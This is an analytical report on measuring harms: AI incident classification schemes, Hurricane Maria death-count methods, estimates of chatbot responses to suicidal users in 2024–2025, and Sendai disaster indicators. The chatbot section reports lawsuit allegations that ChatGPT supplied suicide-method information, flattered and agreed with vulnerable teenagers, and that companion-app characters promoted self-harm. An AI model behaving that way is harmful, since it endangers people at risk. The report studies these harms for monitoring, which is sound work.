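Each disagreement counts as the square of the distance between the ratings, so a gap of three levels counts nine times as much as a gap of one. The two experts scored 0.31 across 100 severity ratings, which means they had 69% as much disagreement as chance would produce. They scored 0.56 on the risk levels in the EU's AI Act, but that figure is based on only ten ratings.

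Several models matched or exceeded the experts' agreement on severity, but that agreement was low, and the comparison favours the models. The experts' score measures agreement between two individual opinions, while each model's score measures agreement with an answer that two people had discussed, which should contain fewer random errors.

Four of the eight models did worse than chance on the EU risk levels. The team then rewrote the instructions, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached the human level on all five classifications. But they developed and tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents, so the result may not hold for other incidents. The team plans a larger study.

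People seem to agree more on narrower questions. In *A pragmatic classification framework*, three or four people judged whether incidents matched a specific description. Their average kappa on whether the harmful event had occurred was 0.80 for self-driving cars and 0.87 for chatbots and self-harm. These are ordinary kappas from small samples, so they aren't directly comparable with 0.31. Still, people probably disagree less when asked whether anyone died, and how many, than when asked for a level from 1 to 5.

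### One fraud under six schemes

Suppose a fraudster clones a woman's voice from an online video, phones her father and persuades him to send $9,000 for bail. Coders would probably classify the case like this:

| Scheme | Likely code | Main information lost |
|---|---|---|
| UN hazard list | TL0107, Social Engineering - Phishing | Use of AI, money lost |
| GMF | Goal: imitate a voice; method: speech synthesis; no clear failure | Fraudster's intent, money lost |
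| MIT causal | Human, intentional, after deployment | Type of crime, money lost |
| MIT domain | Malicious actors | Method, money lost |
| CSET harm | Tangible harm: financial loss | How the fraud worked |
| MIT harm scale, with NIST's thresholds | Financial loss, level 1 | How the fraud worked, exact amount |

GMF fits this case awkwardly because the voice software did what its user wanted. The severity scale gives the father's $9,000 loss the same rating as no loss at all, even if it was all his savings. If a database stores the amount, it can be converted to any scale later, but the amount can't be recovered from a rating of 1.

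A crosswalk, a table that maps one scheme's categories onto another's, works only in some directions. Phishing is deliberate, so an analyst can safely convert TL0107, the UN list's code for phishing, to "human" and "intentional" in the MIT causal taxonomy. The analyst can't convert those two labels back to TL0107, because intentional human acts also include cyberbullying and much else. No table can convert either scheme's codes into a harm, since one phishing call may cost a family its savings and another may cost nothing. Coders have to record cause and harm separately from the start, or go back to the original report.

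Language models make it much easier to reclassify old incidents. To compare the risks that developers and academics anticipate with the harms in AIID, *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) used a model to classify each incident three times under two taxonomies and kept the categories that appeared at least twice. This filters out random errors, but a model that misunderstands a category may make the same mistake all three times.

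Recoding also lets the MIT team apply its three added harm categories to incidents from years ago, as long as the original reports survive and mention the harm. But, as with AIM, changing the model may change the results even when the categories stay the same. The team plans to keep a set of human-reviewed incidents for checking later versions of the tracker, which would help show whether a jump in severe harm came from the incidents or from the new model.

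## Hurricane Maria: two ways to attribute deaths

A database that records cause and harm in separate fields still needs a rule for connecting them. Hurricane Maria, which struck Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017, shows how much that rule can change a death toll. In early December the government's official toll was 64. In August 2018 the governor raised it to 2,975, after commissioning a study from George Washington University. The toll rose because the method changed. Officials had reached the first figure by linking individual deaths to the storm, while the second was an estimate of how many more people had died than usual.

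The storm cut off power, water and medical care across the island. *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* (Kishore, Marqués and colleagues, 2018) found that households went an average of 84 days without electricity before the end of 2017. Someone who survived the wind could still die because the power cut stopped their dialysis or breathing machine.

### Linking deaths to the storm one at a time

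In the United States, doctors, medical examiners and coroners can attribute a death to a disaster on the death certificate. CDC's *Determining and Completing Certificates for Disaster-Related Deaths* (2024), a flow chart from the national public health agency, sets out the steps. The certifier considers whether the person experienced the disaster or unsafe conditions that resulted from it. If so, the certifier considers whether it was a *direct death*, in which the disaster's physical forces killed the person, as when flying debris hits someone. An *indirect death* results from unsafe or unhealthy conditions that the disaster created.

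Suppose a woman with lung disease relies on an electric oxygen machine and dies the day after a hurricane cuts off her power. For such cases, CDC (2026) recommends a "but for" test, in which the certifier considers whether she would have died when she did if the hurricane had not happened. If she would not have, the certifier names the hurricane on her death certificate. If she had instead died of pneumonia two months later, two careful doctors might well disagree about whether her death met the test.

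Puerto Rico's system missed most indirect deaths. A forensic institute had to confirm every disaster death, so either the body had to be taken to San Juan or an examiner had to travel to it. George Washington University's *Ascertainment of the Estimated Excess Mortality from Hurricane María in Puerto Rico* attributes the low toll mainly to conventions that counted only direct deaths, such as drownings and deaths in collapsed buildings.

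The university's researchers also interviewed 26 people involved in certifying and registering deaths. Most doctors had no formal training in completing certificates. CDC's *A Reference Guide for Certification of Deaths* (2017) came out in October, after the storm. When the island's registry circulated CDC's advice, several doctors thought the section for contributing conditions was only for health conditions. Others were reluctant to name the hurricane because the judgement seemed subjective or they feared legal liability. Registry staff could see that deaths had risen well above the usual 75 or so a day, but few of the certificates they checked mentioned the storm.

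Other systems may count too many deaths. In Japan, officials recognise an indirect death when the bereaved family applies for condolence money. *Analysis of Disaster-Related Deaths in the Great East Japan Earthquake* warns that this may inflate the number. The system could also miss people with no surviving relatives to apply.

Guidelines for loss databases also differ on indirect deaths. *Guidelines on Measuring Losses from Disasters* (2015), from the international research programme Integrated Research on Disaster Risk (IRDR), counts people who "lost their life because the event happened". This includes indirect deaths within days, weeks or months, but generally excludes those that follow years later, such as deaths from radiation released by a damaged power plant. *Guidance for Recording and Sharing Disaster Damage and Loss Data* (2015), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre,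 has a narrower definition, which covers people who died "as a direct result of the disaster". The woman with the oxygen machine would count under IRDR's definition but perhaps not under the Commission's. IRDR treats all drought deaths as indirect, so a database limited to direct deaths would record none for any drought.

### Subtracting the expected deaths

The other method does not require anyone to decide why a particular person died:

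excess deaths = observed deaths − expected deaths

Suppose an island normally has 1,000 deaths in October, and 1,150 people die in the October after a hurricane. The excess is 150. But suppose a tenth of the residents had left before the month began. If they were as likely to die as everyone else, the expected number of deaths among those who stayed would be 900, and the excess would be 250. If most of those who left were young and healthy, the expected number might be 980 and the excess 170. The excess therefore depends on how many people left and on their age and health.

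For Puerto Rico, George Washington University's researchers used death records from July 2010 to August 2017 to estimate how deaths varied with the season, age, sex and the economic development of each municipality. They projected this pattern forward to September 2017 to February 2018. From migration data and a survey of air travellers, they estimated that the population fell by about 8% over those months, from 3.33 million to 3.05 million, and they lowered the expected deaths to match. The register showed 16,608 deaths, against 13,633 expected:

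16,608 − 13,633 = 2,975

The 95% confidence interval ran from 2,658 to 3,290, but it doesn't cover the uncertainty about migration. The same team published a second estimate in Santos-Burgoa, Sandberg and colleagues' *Differential and persistent risk of excess mortality from Hurricane Maria* (2018). If the population had followed the census projections, with no exodus after the storm, the excess would be 1,191, with an interval from 836 to 1,544 that doesn't overlap the first.

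The team was right to prefer the estimate that accounts for the exodus, because people who had moved to Florida were no longer at risk of dying in Puerto Rico, but the estimate's assumptions about those people are more doubtful. *Derivation of Rate Ratios*, a critique of the study, examines the death rates that the study's two scenarios imply. In the published totals, allowing for the exodus lowered expected deaths by about 12%, from 15,417 to 13,633, although the population in mid-February was only about 8% smaller than in September. Unless many more people had left and come back in between, the model implies that those who left were more likely to die than the average resident.

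Kishore and colleagues found a median age of 25 among people who had left their households and not returned, compared with 50 among the others. The true gap may be smaller, because their survey could not cover households that had left together. Seriously ill people also had good reasons to leave. If 8% of residents had been away for all six months and their death rate had been average, there would have been about 2,400 excess deaths.

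Other evidence supports a higher figure. *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* cites a review of the competing estimates, which concluded there may have been 3,000 to 3,500 excess deaths once displacement was taken into account. The island's register also omits people who left after the storm and died elsewhere. Medical Xpress' *Study shows higher death toll* (2022) describes research on deaths among Puerto Ricans living on the US mainland, and the researchers call for jurisdictions to share their data. The true toll was very probably far above 64, but how close it was to 2,975 is less certain than the published interval suggests.

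### The household survey

Kishore and colleagues estimated 4,645 excess deaths without using the official death register for the months after the storm. The government had stopped sharing its mortality data in December 2017 and refused the researchers' request for access. Early in 2018, the researchers sent interviewers to 3,299 randomly chosen households with 9,522 members in total. Respondents reported 18 deaths in 2017 before the hurricane and 38 between the hurricane and the end of the year.

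The interviewers' results covered 102 days, so the team converted them to a yearly rate:

38 ÷ [(9,522 − 18) × 102/365] = 14.3 deaths per 1,000 people

This was 62% higher than the official rate of about 8.8 for the same period in 2016. Scaling the difference to the whole island gave 4,645 excess deaths, with a 95% confidence interval from 793 to 8,498.

The interval is wide because the estimate rests on only 38 deaths. Each represented about 320 deaths on the island, so five fewer in the sample would have lowered the estimate by about 1,600. A later review, *Hurricane María and Public Health in Puerto Rico*, cites the survey as showing that "perhaps as many as" 4,645 people died, which presents the middle of the range as its upper limit.

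The two studies also cover different periods. For September to December, George Washington University estimated 2,098 deaths, less than half the survey's figure but well within the survey's confidence interval. The results are therefore statistically compatible, even though the headline numbers look contradictory.

Kishore and colleagues thought their figure was probably too low. The survey could not capture deaths in one-person households, because nobody was left to report them. Adjusting for this and for household size raised the estimate to 5,740. However, the people in the sample were older on average than the island's population in 2016, which would raise the death rate even without a hurricane. The team replied that death rates had risen across age groups.

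The register gives a better check. The survey's rate implies about 12,100 deaths in 102 days, while the register has 11,375 for all of September to December, which is 20 days longer. Unless roughly 2,000 deaths never reached the register, the survey's central estimate was too high. The survey was mainly valuable as independent evidence that the official toll was far too low, when outsiders could not see the government's data.

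The interviews also covered causes of death, which a total does not show. Respondents attributed about a third of the deaths after the storm to delayed or interrupted medical care, and nearly one in ten directly to the hurricane. The team could not verify these accounts.

### What each method shows about one person

A death certificate that names the hurricane records a judgement that the storm contributed to a particular person's death. It can help the family qualify for disaster aid, and it gives researchers a cause to try to prevent. The judgement may be wrong, and a certificate that omits the storm is only weak evidence that the storm was not involved.

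Excess mortality gives the number of additional deaths but doesn't identify which deaths were additional, so it can't show whether the woman with the oxygen machine was one of the 2,975 or would have died that winter anyway. GW Today's *Poor, Elderly Puerto Ricans Faced Risk of Dying* reports that the university's researchers hoped to interview families to find out how the hurricane had contributed to the deaths.

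The estimate does show which groups were worst affected. Santos-Burgoa and colleagues found 43% more deaths than expected in the least developed municipalities and 33% more among men aged 65 or older. A government can use these figures to decide where to send generators and nurses without knowing the cause of each death.

Excess deaths are also a net figure. If a storm closes roads and prevents some fatal car crashes, the avoided deaths cancel out some of the deaths it caused. A disaster can hasten the deaths of frail people who would have died a few months later. *Global Assessment of COVID-19 Mortality Displacement From 2020 to 2024* looks for this effect by checking whether deaths later fall below the expected trend. When they do, a longer study period gives a smaller excess, although the people who died early still lost months of life.

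The university recommended calling the statistical estimate "excess" deaths and the confirmed cases "attributable" deaths. The US National Academies report *A Framework for Assessing Mortality and Morbidity After Large-Scale Disasters* (2020) also keeps both methods. Its expert committee warned that expecting a single toll for each disaster leaves the numbers open to confusion and manipulation.

### When excess mortality works

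Maria suited this method unusually well. It needs five things:

- **A reliable count of all deaths.** Fewer than 0.1% of Puerto Rico's records lacked the person's age or sex. Registration did slow down after the storm, from an average of 12 days to 17, so a very early estimate would have missed some deaths.
- **A stable background rate.** Puerto Rico's death rate had been falling slowly since 2010 and rose each winter, so researchers could project it. An epidemic in the same months would have made the storm's effect much harder to isolate.
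- **A dated event.** Maria has an exact date, but the university used monthly data. Its total therefore starts on 1 September and includes any deaths from Hurricane Irma, which passed the island on 6 September.
- **A defined population.** The dispute over migration shows what happens when researchers are unsure who was still on the island.
- **An effect larger than normal variation.** The 64 official deaths amount to less than 0.5% of the 13,633 expected over six months. Chance alone could easily move such a total by 200.

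The last condition limits the method to large effects. If Maria had killed only 64 people, the deaths would probably not have shown up in the statistics, and officials would have had to investigate them individually. Deaths linked to chatbots may also be too few to show up in the statistics.

### Recording a toll that changes

A loss database should record the method used for each figure. IRDR recommends giving every loss figure a reliability rating, such as high, moderate or low confidence, and a comment field for the causes of death and for changes as new information arrives. The Joint Research Centre recommends recording each figure's date, author and method, along with a score from 1 to 5. Its model also allows several versions of the losses from one event, including estimates by different organisations, whereas EM-DAT's staff choose one value when their sources conflict.

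Applied to Maria, a record of this kind might look like the table below. The final column gives reasons for a lower reliability score.

| Published | Attribution rule | Period | Deaths | 95% interval | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017, official count | Officials link each death to the storm | From 20 September | 64 | None | Misses most indirect deaths |
| May 2018, Kishore and colleagues | Excess over 2016, from a household survey | 20 September to 31 December | 4,645 | 793 to 8,498 | Only 38 deaths in the sample |
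| August 2018, George Washington University | Excess, allowing for the exodus | September to February | 2,975 | 2,658 to 3,290 | Uncertain death rates among people who left |
| November 2018, Santos-Burgoa and colleagues | Excess, with no exodus | September to February | 1,191 | 836 to 1,544 | Too many people in the expected count |

*In Development* argues that agencies should publish ranges to show that a toll is provisional. *Estimating and Characterizing COVID-19 Deaths, Puerto Rico, March–July 2020* later gave such a range for Covid-19, with confirmed and probable deaths as the lower bound and excess deaths as the upper bound. The same approach would give 64 to 2,975 for Maria, which is a more honest summary than either number alone. But agencies that publish a range still need a rule for which deaths to attribute to the storm. Even a carefully calculated margin of error around the 64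 direct deaths would not have reached 2,975, because most of the missing deaths were of a kind that officials were not counting.

Keeping the old versions also allows consistent comparisons over time. If a database replaced 64 with 2,975, Maria would look far deadlier than earlier hurricanes for which officials had counted only direct deaths. With both figures, an analyst can compare the 64 with those older tolls and the 2,975 with excess mortality estimates for other storms.

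## Chatbots and self-harm, 2024 to 2025: attribution, exposure and trend

Chatbots have had no visible effect on suicide statistics, whereas Hurricane Maria raised the number of deaths in Puerto Rico enough to show up in the statistics there. Most of the public evidence that chatbots have contributed to any suicides comes from lawsuits.

### What the lawsuits have established

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of the companion chatbot app Character.AI, alleging that defects in the app had caused the death of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed without deciding whether they were true. The parties later settled, and Garcia permanently withdrew the case in October 2026. Moen (2026) reviewed court records for the app maker Veisund in *ai chatbot lawsuits* and found that no court had held a chatbot company liable for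 a death or injury by 25 October 2026.

The best-known case against OpenAI concerns Adam Raine, a Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. His parents allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods and "pulled Adam deeper into a dark and hopeless place" (quoted in Los Angeles Times, 2025). OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (Claims Journal, 2025) reports that the company told the court Raine had described suicidal thoughts dating from several years before he first used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. This doesn't rule out the parents' account, since a chatbot can recommend help many times and still make a person's condition worse.

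More suits followed, and in February 2026 San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) grouped 12 of them for joint handling. By December there were 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The plaintiffs mostly argue that OpenAI designed a defective product. In the first group of suits, their lawyers objected to ChatGPT's memory for intimate details, its imitation of human empathy and its tendency to agree with users. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would exempt it from the stricter law on products.

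The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of the number of deaths. Fortune (2025) reported that four of the seven people named in a batch of suits from November 2025 had died by suicide. A single event can also lead to several suits. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes a federal case over a man who killed his mother and himself, whose family had already sued in a state court over the same deaths. Classifying cases by the court's location would also count the death of the son in the Focal News report as American, although his family lives in Lebanon.

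Eight state attorneys general also announced suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Moen notes that the states rely on consumer-protection law. Such cases usually depend on what a company did and told its customers, so even if the states win, the cause of any particular death might remain unsettled.

### Three attribution rules

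A database could use any of three rules to link a suicide to a chatbot:

| Rule | What someone would have to show |
|---|---|
| AI was present | The person used a chatbot shortly before dying |
| AI contributed | The conversations were one of the influences that led to the death |
| The death would not have happened otherwise | Without the conversations, the person would not have died when they did |

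The first rule would include thousands of deaths that chatbots had nothing to do with. In a memorandum filed with the San Francisco court, the plaintiffs' lawyers cite an OpenAI figure of 67.7 million weekly ChatGPT users in the United States in August 2025, about a fifth of the population. About 49,000 people in the country die by suicide each year, according to national death records. If weekly users died by suicide at the same rate as everyone else, they would account for nearly 10,000 of these deaths even if ChatGPT had no effect on suicide.

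Conversations about suicide are stronger evidence, but people who are already suicidal are more likely to start them. The Lebanese boy's father told the broadcaster KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*). A count like this doesn't show what the boy would have done without the chatbot.

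Applying the second rule takes judgement, as does a doctor's decision to name a hurricane on a death certificate. Chat logs help because they preserve the exact words and times, whereas a doctor often has to rely on relatives' memories. But the logs leave out most of the person's life, including illness, family conflict and conversations with other people.

The third rule, the "but for" test that the CDC recommends for disaster deaths, is the hardest to meet. If a chatbot deepened the despair of someone who would have died that week anyway, it would have contributed to the death, but the death would fail the test. Raine's history of suicidal thoughts makes the test harder to apply to his death, though it doesn't show that he would have died without ChatGPT.

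The court record so far supports only the first rule in most of these cases. A database should therefore label the other two as allegations, even after a settlement.

### Why excess deaths would not show up

Excess mortality, which worked for Hurricane Maria, is of little help here because the yearly number of suicides varies widely for other reasons. If suicides were independent events, chance alone would typically move a yearly total of 49,000 by up to about 430 in either direction (roughly twice the square root of 49,000). Actual changes are larger because economic conditions, access to guns and many other influences also vary. Before ChatGPT existed, the total rose by about 2,200, from roughly 46,000 in 2020 to 48,200 in 2021.

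If chatbots added 400 suicides in a year, the increase would be indistinguishable from normal variation. If all 33 coordinated lawsuits concerned American suicides in a single year, those deaths would make up 0.07% of that year's US total. The lack of a visible rise is therefore only weak evidence that chatbots are safe, especially because any deaths they prevented would offset some of those they caused.

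Researchers could study a smaller group, such as teenagers who use companion apps. In a group with 2,500 suicides a year, the annual total would typically vary by up to about 100 by chance, so an increase of 200 might be noticeable. Researchers would still need to explain why suicides had risen in that group and not in similar groups that rarely used chatbots.

### A question with four parts

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* avoids the problem of attributing deaths by counting something else: chatbot responses. Its researchers start by writing a question with four parts, which they call SORT:

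- **Subject:** conversations between US users and chatbots.
- **Opportunity:** the user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm.
- **Risk event:** the chatbot encourages these thoughts or self-harm, or fails to discourage them.
- **Timeframe:** each calendar year, here 2024 and 2025.

The subject and opportunity together define the exposure, and the risk event defines the harm. Changing any of the three can change the answer. If the subject were teenagers and the risk event were suicide, the question would be closer to what the lawsuits allege, but there would be hardly any data to answer it.

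The researchers then estimate harm and exposure separately, using the best of four tiers of evidence available for each:

1. They read the number directly from an authoritative source, such as mandatory crash reports.
2. They combine several partial sources into an estimate.
3. They ask experts for a plausible range.
4. They give no estimate, because the range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts can't agree.

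The result has the same confidence level as the less certain of the two estimates. The fourth tier is valuable because it stops an analyst from treating missing data as evidence of no harm.

Finally, they compare the two years and assign one of four trend classes:

| | Harm per exposure falls | Harm per exposure rises |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rises** | Mitigating | Escalating |
| **Exposure falls** | Receding | Concentrating |

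The result is called unclassifiable if one of the trends can't be determined. The names are easy to misread, because a "mitigating" trend can include a large rise in total harm if use grows faster than the product improves.

### Reproducing the estimate

No public source counts these conversations, so the researchers used second-tier evidence. Their calculation for January 2024 goes roughly like this:

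1. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users worldwide. About 18% were in the United States, which gives 25 million.
2. ChatGPT received about 75% of web traffic to the main chatbots. Dividing 25 million by 0.75 gives about 34 million weekly US users of all chatbots.
3. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Applied to 34 million users, that is about 50,000 conversations a week, or 220,000 in the month.
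4. From OpenAI's tests of its models, the researchers estimated that 60% of responses were "undesired" at the time. That gives about 130,000 undesired responses in January.

They repeated this for every month, filling gaps in the user figures with straight lines. By December 2025 the number of weekly US users had grown to about 243 million. The estimated share of undesired responses stayed at 60% until July 2025, fell to 20% in August and September, after OpenAI released GPT-5, and then to 8% from October, after an update. The yearly totals are:

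| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 ÷ 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3.0 |
| Conversations with an undesired response (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Harm per exposure | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.56 |

The study prints the last ratio as "3/1.7 = 0.55", with the fraction upside down. Three divided by 1.7 is 1.76, which would mean that chatbots had become more harmful per conversation. The correct ratio is 0.33 ÷ 0.60 = 0.56, a fall of 44%. The error doesn't change the classification of "mitigating", because harm per exposure nearly halved, even though exposure tripled and total harm rose by two-thirds.

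### Composite records in numbers

The researchers also used their searches of the AI trackers to set a lower bound, reasoning that true harm can't be less than recorded harm. They used a language model to check whether each AIID entry matched the question and to estimate how many harms it covered. There were two matching entries for 2024, covering one harm each, and 12 for 2025, covering an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 harms.

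If the figures are taken literally, harm grew by a factor of 5,000 to 55,000 in one year. Two composite records account for almost all of this increase. One covers chatbot characters, found on several platforms, that appeared designed to promote harms including suicide. The other covers OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. That statement describes exposure rather than harm, because a user who mentions suicide may get a good response. Its inclusion means the figure of 10,014 is not a true lower bound.

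The counts of individual cases alone are much less alarming. From 2024 to 2025, they rose from two to six in AIID and from one to three in AIM. Both counts tripled, as did the estimated exposure, but they are far too small to establish a rate. The researchers' software is meant to report no trend if either year has fewer than three matching entries, and AIID had only two for 2024. The researchers nevertheless mention that the lower bounds point in the same direction as their main estimate.

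The composite records had little effect here, because even 110,025 is under 3% of the 4 million in the main estimate, but they would badly mislead anyone who charted the database's harm counts directly. The same problem affects the study's figures for deepfake investment scams. AIID had 13 matching entries for 2024, with 13 to 1,101 victims, and 21 for 2025, with 23 to 970,166. Analysts should total individual cases and composite records separately, and check what each composite record measures before using its number.

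### How far to trust the result

The main weakness is that the fall in harm per exposure comes almost entirely from the figures for the share of undesired responses. The researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by that share, so dividing harm by exposure returns an average of the share. The 0.60 for 2024 is the 60% they started with. User numbers affect the 2025 average only by giving more weight to the later months, when more people were using chatbots.

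OpenAI supplied the underlying test results, and it has an interest in showing improvement. It tested the models on "challenging" conversations about suicide and self-harm, which are probably harder to handle than typical ones, so 4 million may be too high. It could also be too low, because models tend to do worse in long conversations and some users may have chosen an older model after the update. The published results don't cover models before GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024, so the 60% for the first months of that year is an assumption.

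The researchers also applied OpenAI's figures to every other chatbot. This matters more for 2025 because ChatGPT's share of use was shrinking. Google had not published a comparable figure for its Gemini chatbot by May 2026. In a RAND study described by Fortune (2025), ChatGPT, Gemini and Anthropic's Claude all gave inconsistent answers to some prompts about suicide. All three therefore have the problem, but they may not fail equally often or have improved at the same time.

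Companion apps are an even worse fit. Character.AI had 28 million monthly users in 2024 and 45 million in 2025. That is far fewer than ChatGPT, but many of these users are teenagers, and the app's characters tend to agree with users instead of challenging them. Most of the widely reported suicides involve teenagers. An average dominated by adults asking ChatGPT questions could improve while the risk to a 14-year-old on a companion app increased.

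Exposure is uncertain too. The 0.15% figure comes from a single report in October 2025, but the researchers applied it to both years. Because it is a share of users, it misses repeat conversations in the same week and may count a conversation twice if it continues into a second week. It also covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, although the question includes anyone seeking support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

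The American share of users could change the conclusion about total harm. Figures in the plaintiffs' memorandum put that share at less than 10% (67.7 million of just over 700 million), compared with the study's 18%. If the lower share applied in both years, harm would be about 1.3 million in 2024 and 2.2 million in 2025, and the trend would be the same. But if the share fell from 18% in 2024 to 10% in 2025 as ChatGPT spread abroad, harm would have decreased slightly, from 2.4 million to about 2.2 million.

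Yearly totals also don't show how harm changed during 2025. Under the study's assumptions, total harm was higher in 2025 than in 2024, but monthly undesired responses peaked at roughly 650,000 in July 2025 and fell to about 130,000 in December, the same as in January 2024. The researchers acknowledge that their classifier cannot detect a rise and fall within a period. Monthly figures would have been more useful to a regulator deciding whether to act in January 2026.

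Finally, the estimate counts undesired responses rather than injuries, so it is better evidence of how chatbots respond than of how many people they hurt. Some of the 4 million responses may have contributed to a death, many probably had no lasting effect, and nobody knows the proportions. A response that failed to mention a helpline adds as much to the total as one that encouraged a suicide. If OpenAI's update eliminated the milder failures but not the worst ones, measured harm per exposure would fall sharply while the number of deaths stayed the same.

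### What the 58.6% means

The researchers give "mitigating" a weight of only 58.6%, "escalating" 9.8% and "unclassifiable" 31.6%. To get these weights, they assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. They then drew many random values within these margins and classified each result, treating changes of less than about 5% as flat.

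With these inputs, about 82% of the draws are classed as mitigating and 14% as escalating. The researchers then applied a penalty for disagreement about the direction of the trend. They subtracted the 14% from the 82%, divided the remaining 68% or so between the two classes in the original proportions, and labelled the rest "unclassifiable". The resulting mitigating score of 58.6% is deliberately cautious. If the assumptions are right, it understates the probability that harm per exposure fell.

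The assumptions are rough, however, and they make the results look too uncertain in some respects and too certain in others. The classifier treats errors in harm and exposure as unrelated, but a mistake in the number of users affects both equally and largely cancels out when one is divided by the other. In that respect, the trend in harm per exposure is more certain than the score suggests. But random draws can't correct for differences between test conversations and real ones. The increase in total harm is also less certain than the table implies, because a factor of 1.7 is smaller than the margin of error on each estimate. Total harm falls in about 15% of the draws.

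OpenAI could narrow these margins considerably. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports the Raines' claim that the company had comprehensive records of the topics of their son's conversations. If so, OpenAI could publish monthly counts of relevant conversations and have outsiders rate a random sample of the responses. That would replace several of the study's assumptions with measurements, at least for ChatGPT.

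### Better and worse denominators

Self-driving cars show how much good records help. The mandatory American crash reports contain 537 relevant entries for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. These cars drove an estimated 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. Reported crashes nearly doubled, but the rate fell from 9.4 to about 5.5 per million miles. The classifier assigns "mitigating" a weight of 91%.

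The mileage for 2025 is still an estimate. The researchers scaled up from the miles driven by Waymo, the largest operator, using the average of two figures for its share of the industry, 49% and 68%. With the lower share, the 2025 rate would be about 4.4 crashes per million miles, and with the higher one about 7.5. Both are below the 2024 rate, so the conclusion that the rate fell would hold even if the mileage estimate were far off. Few other AI harms have a measure of exposure as clear as miles driven.

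Cyberattacks have no such unit. The researchers asked how many large financial organisations suffered data breaches after attacks that used AI. In data from the telecoms company Verizon, recorded breaches at large organisations fell from 117 to 50 from one 12-month period to the next, while those across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Verizon did not know the size of most of the organisations, and the firms that contribute its data change from year to year, so the researchers could not tell whether breaches at large organisations had actually risen or fallen.

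Exposure was even harder to estimate, because attackers don't announce their attempts and companies rarely publicise the ones that fail. Nor did any source separate attacks that used AI from the rest. The researchers assumed that practically all sophisticated attacks now use it, which is plausible but makes the question one about cybercrime in general rather than AI. They judged the trend unclassifiable, and suggested that government agencies might be able to determine it from the confidential breach reports they receive.

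Deepfake investment scams were unclassifiable for a different reason. Harm probably rose, since complaints to the FBI about investment fraud of all kinds increased by about half between 2024 and 2025. But the FBI did not report complaints that mentioned AI separately until 2025, so there is no earlier figure to compare. The researchers also needed the number of scam attempts that reached Americans to measure exposure. The best figure they had was the number of adults who use the internet, 249 million, which has barely changed since 2023. Using it would make any rise in fraud look like a rise in risk per person. Security companies report large increases in deepfakes, but their figures cover other countries and other kinds of attack.

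The researchers thought exposure had probably grown faster than harm, which would make the trend "mitigating", but they were right not to classify it on a guess. They recommend surveys for harms that are too common or too private for incident reports. For scams, a yearly survey could ask a random sample of adults how many suspicious investment offers they had received and whether they had lost money. This would measure both exposure and harm, although many people would not know whether the face in a video offer was real.

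## The Sendai Framework: indicators, baselines and a statistical standard

A yearly survey of scams can show a trend only if its questions stay the same and everyone agrees which earlier year to compare with. For disasters, governments have tried to agree on both what to measure and which years to compare with. In March 2015, at a UN conference in Sendai, Japan, they agreed seven global targets, and in February 2017 the General Assembly endorsed 38 indicators to measure progress towards them.

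The core indicators of the Hyogo Framework, the previous UN agreement on disasters, covered inputs and not outcomes, according to the UN disaster office, now called UNDRR (UNISDR 2019). A government could therefore report good progress while disasters killed more of its people. Four of the seven Sendai targets measure outcomes.

### Seven targets and three formulas

PreventionWeb's *Sendai Framework Indicators* gives the full list, which looks like this in outline:

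| Target | Aim | Indicators | Deadline or comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fewer deaths per 100,000 people | 3 | 2020–2030 against 2005–2015 |
| B | Fewer affected people per 100,000 | 5 | 2020–2030 against 2005–2015 |
| C | Lower direct economic loss relative to global GDP | 6 | By 2030 |
| D | Less damage to critical infrastructure and less disruption of basic services | 8 | By 2030 |
| E | More countries with national and local disaster strategies | 2 | By 2020 |
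| F | More international support for developing countries | 8 | By 2030 |
| G | Wider access to early warnings and risk information | 6 | By 2030 |

Only targets A and B name a baseline period. The main formulas for the first three targets are:

death rate = (deaths + missing people) ÷ population × 100,000

affected rate = directly affected people ÷ population × 100,000

economic loss ratio = direct economic loss ÷ GDP

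Suppose a country has 20 million people and a GDP of $200 billion, and disasters in one year leave 90 people dead and 10 missing, affect 400,000 and destroy $500 million of property. Its rate of dead and missing is 0.5 per 100,000 people, its affected rate is 2,000 per 100,000 and its economic loss is 0.25% of GDP.

The numerators are the complicated part of these calculations. The affected rate combines people who were injured or fell ill, people whose homes were damaged or destroyed, and people who lost their livelihoods. Simply adding these groups would count a farmer three times if he was injured and lost both his home and his livelihood. Economic loss covers farming, other productive assets, housing, critical infrastructure and cultural heritage, but excludes indirect losses.

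A draft of the indicators would also have counted evacuees and people who received food aid as affected, according to *Technical review on indicators to monitor global targets of the Sendai Framework* (Maskrey, 2015), a presentation to a UN briefing. The final list includes neither group under target B, but it has an indicator for people protected by evacuation under target G. Leaving evacuees out of target B makes sense, because a good flood warning would otherwise make a country's figures worse. But UNISDR's *SDG indicator metadata* (2023), the official notes on how to calculate these rates, still includes evacuated and displaced people in the definition of "directly affected". As a result, two governments could each follow an official document and report the same evacuation differently.

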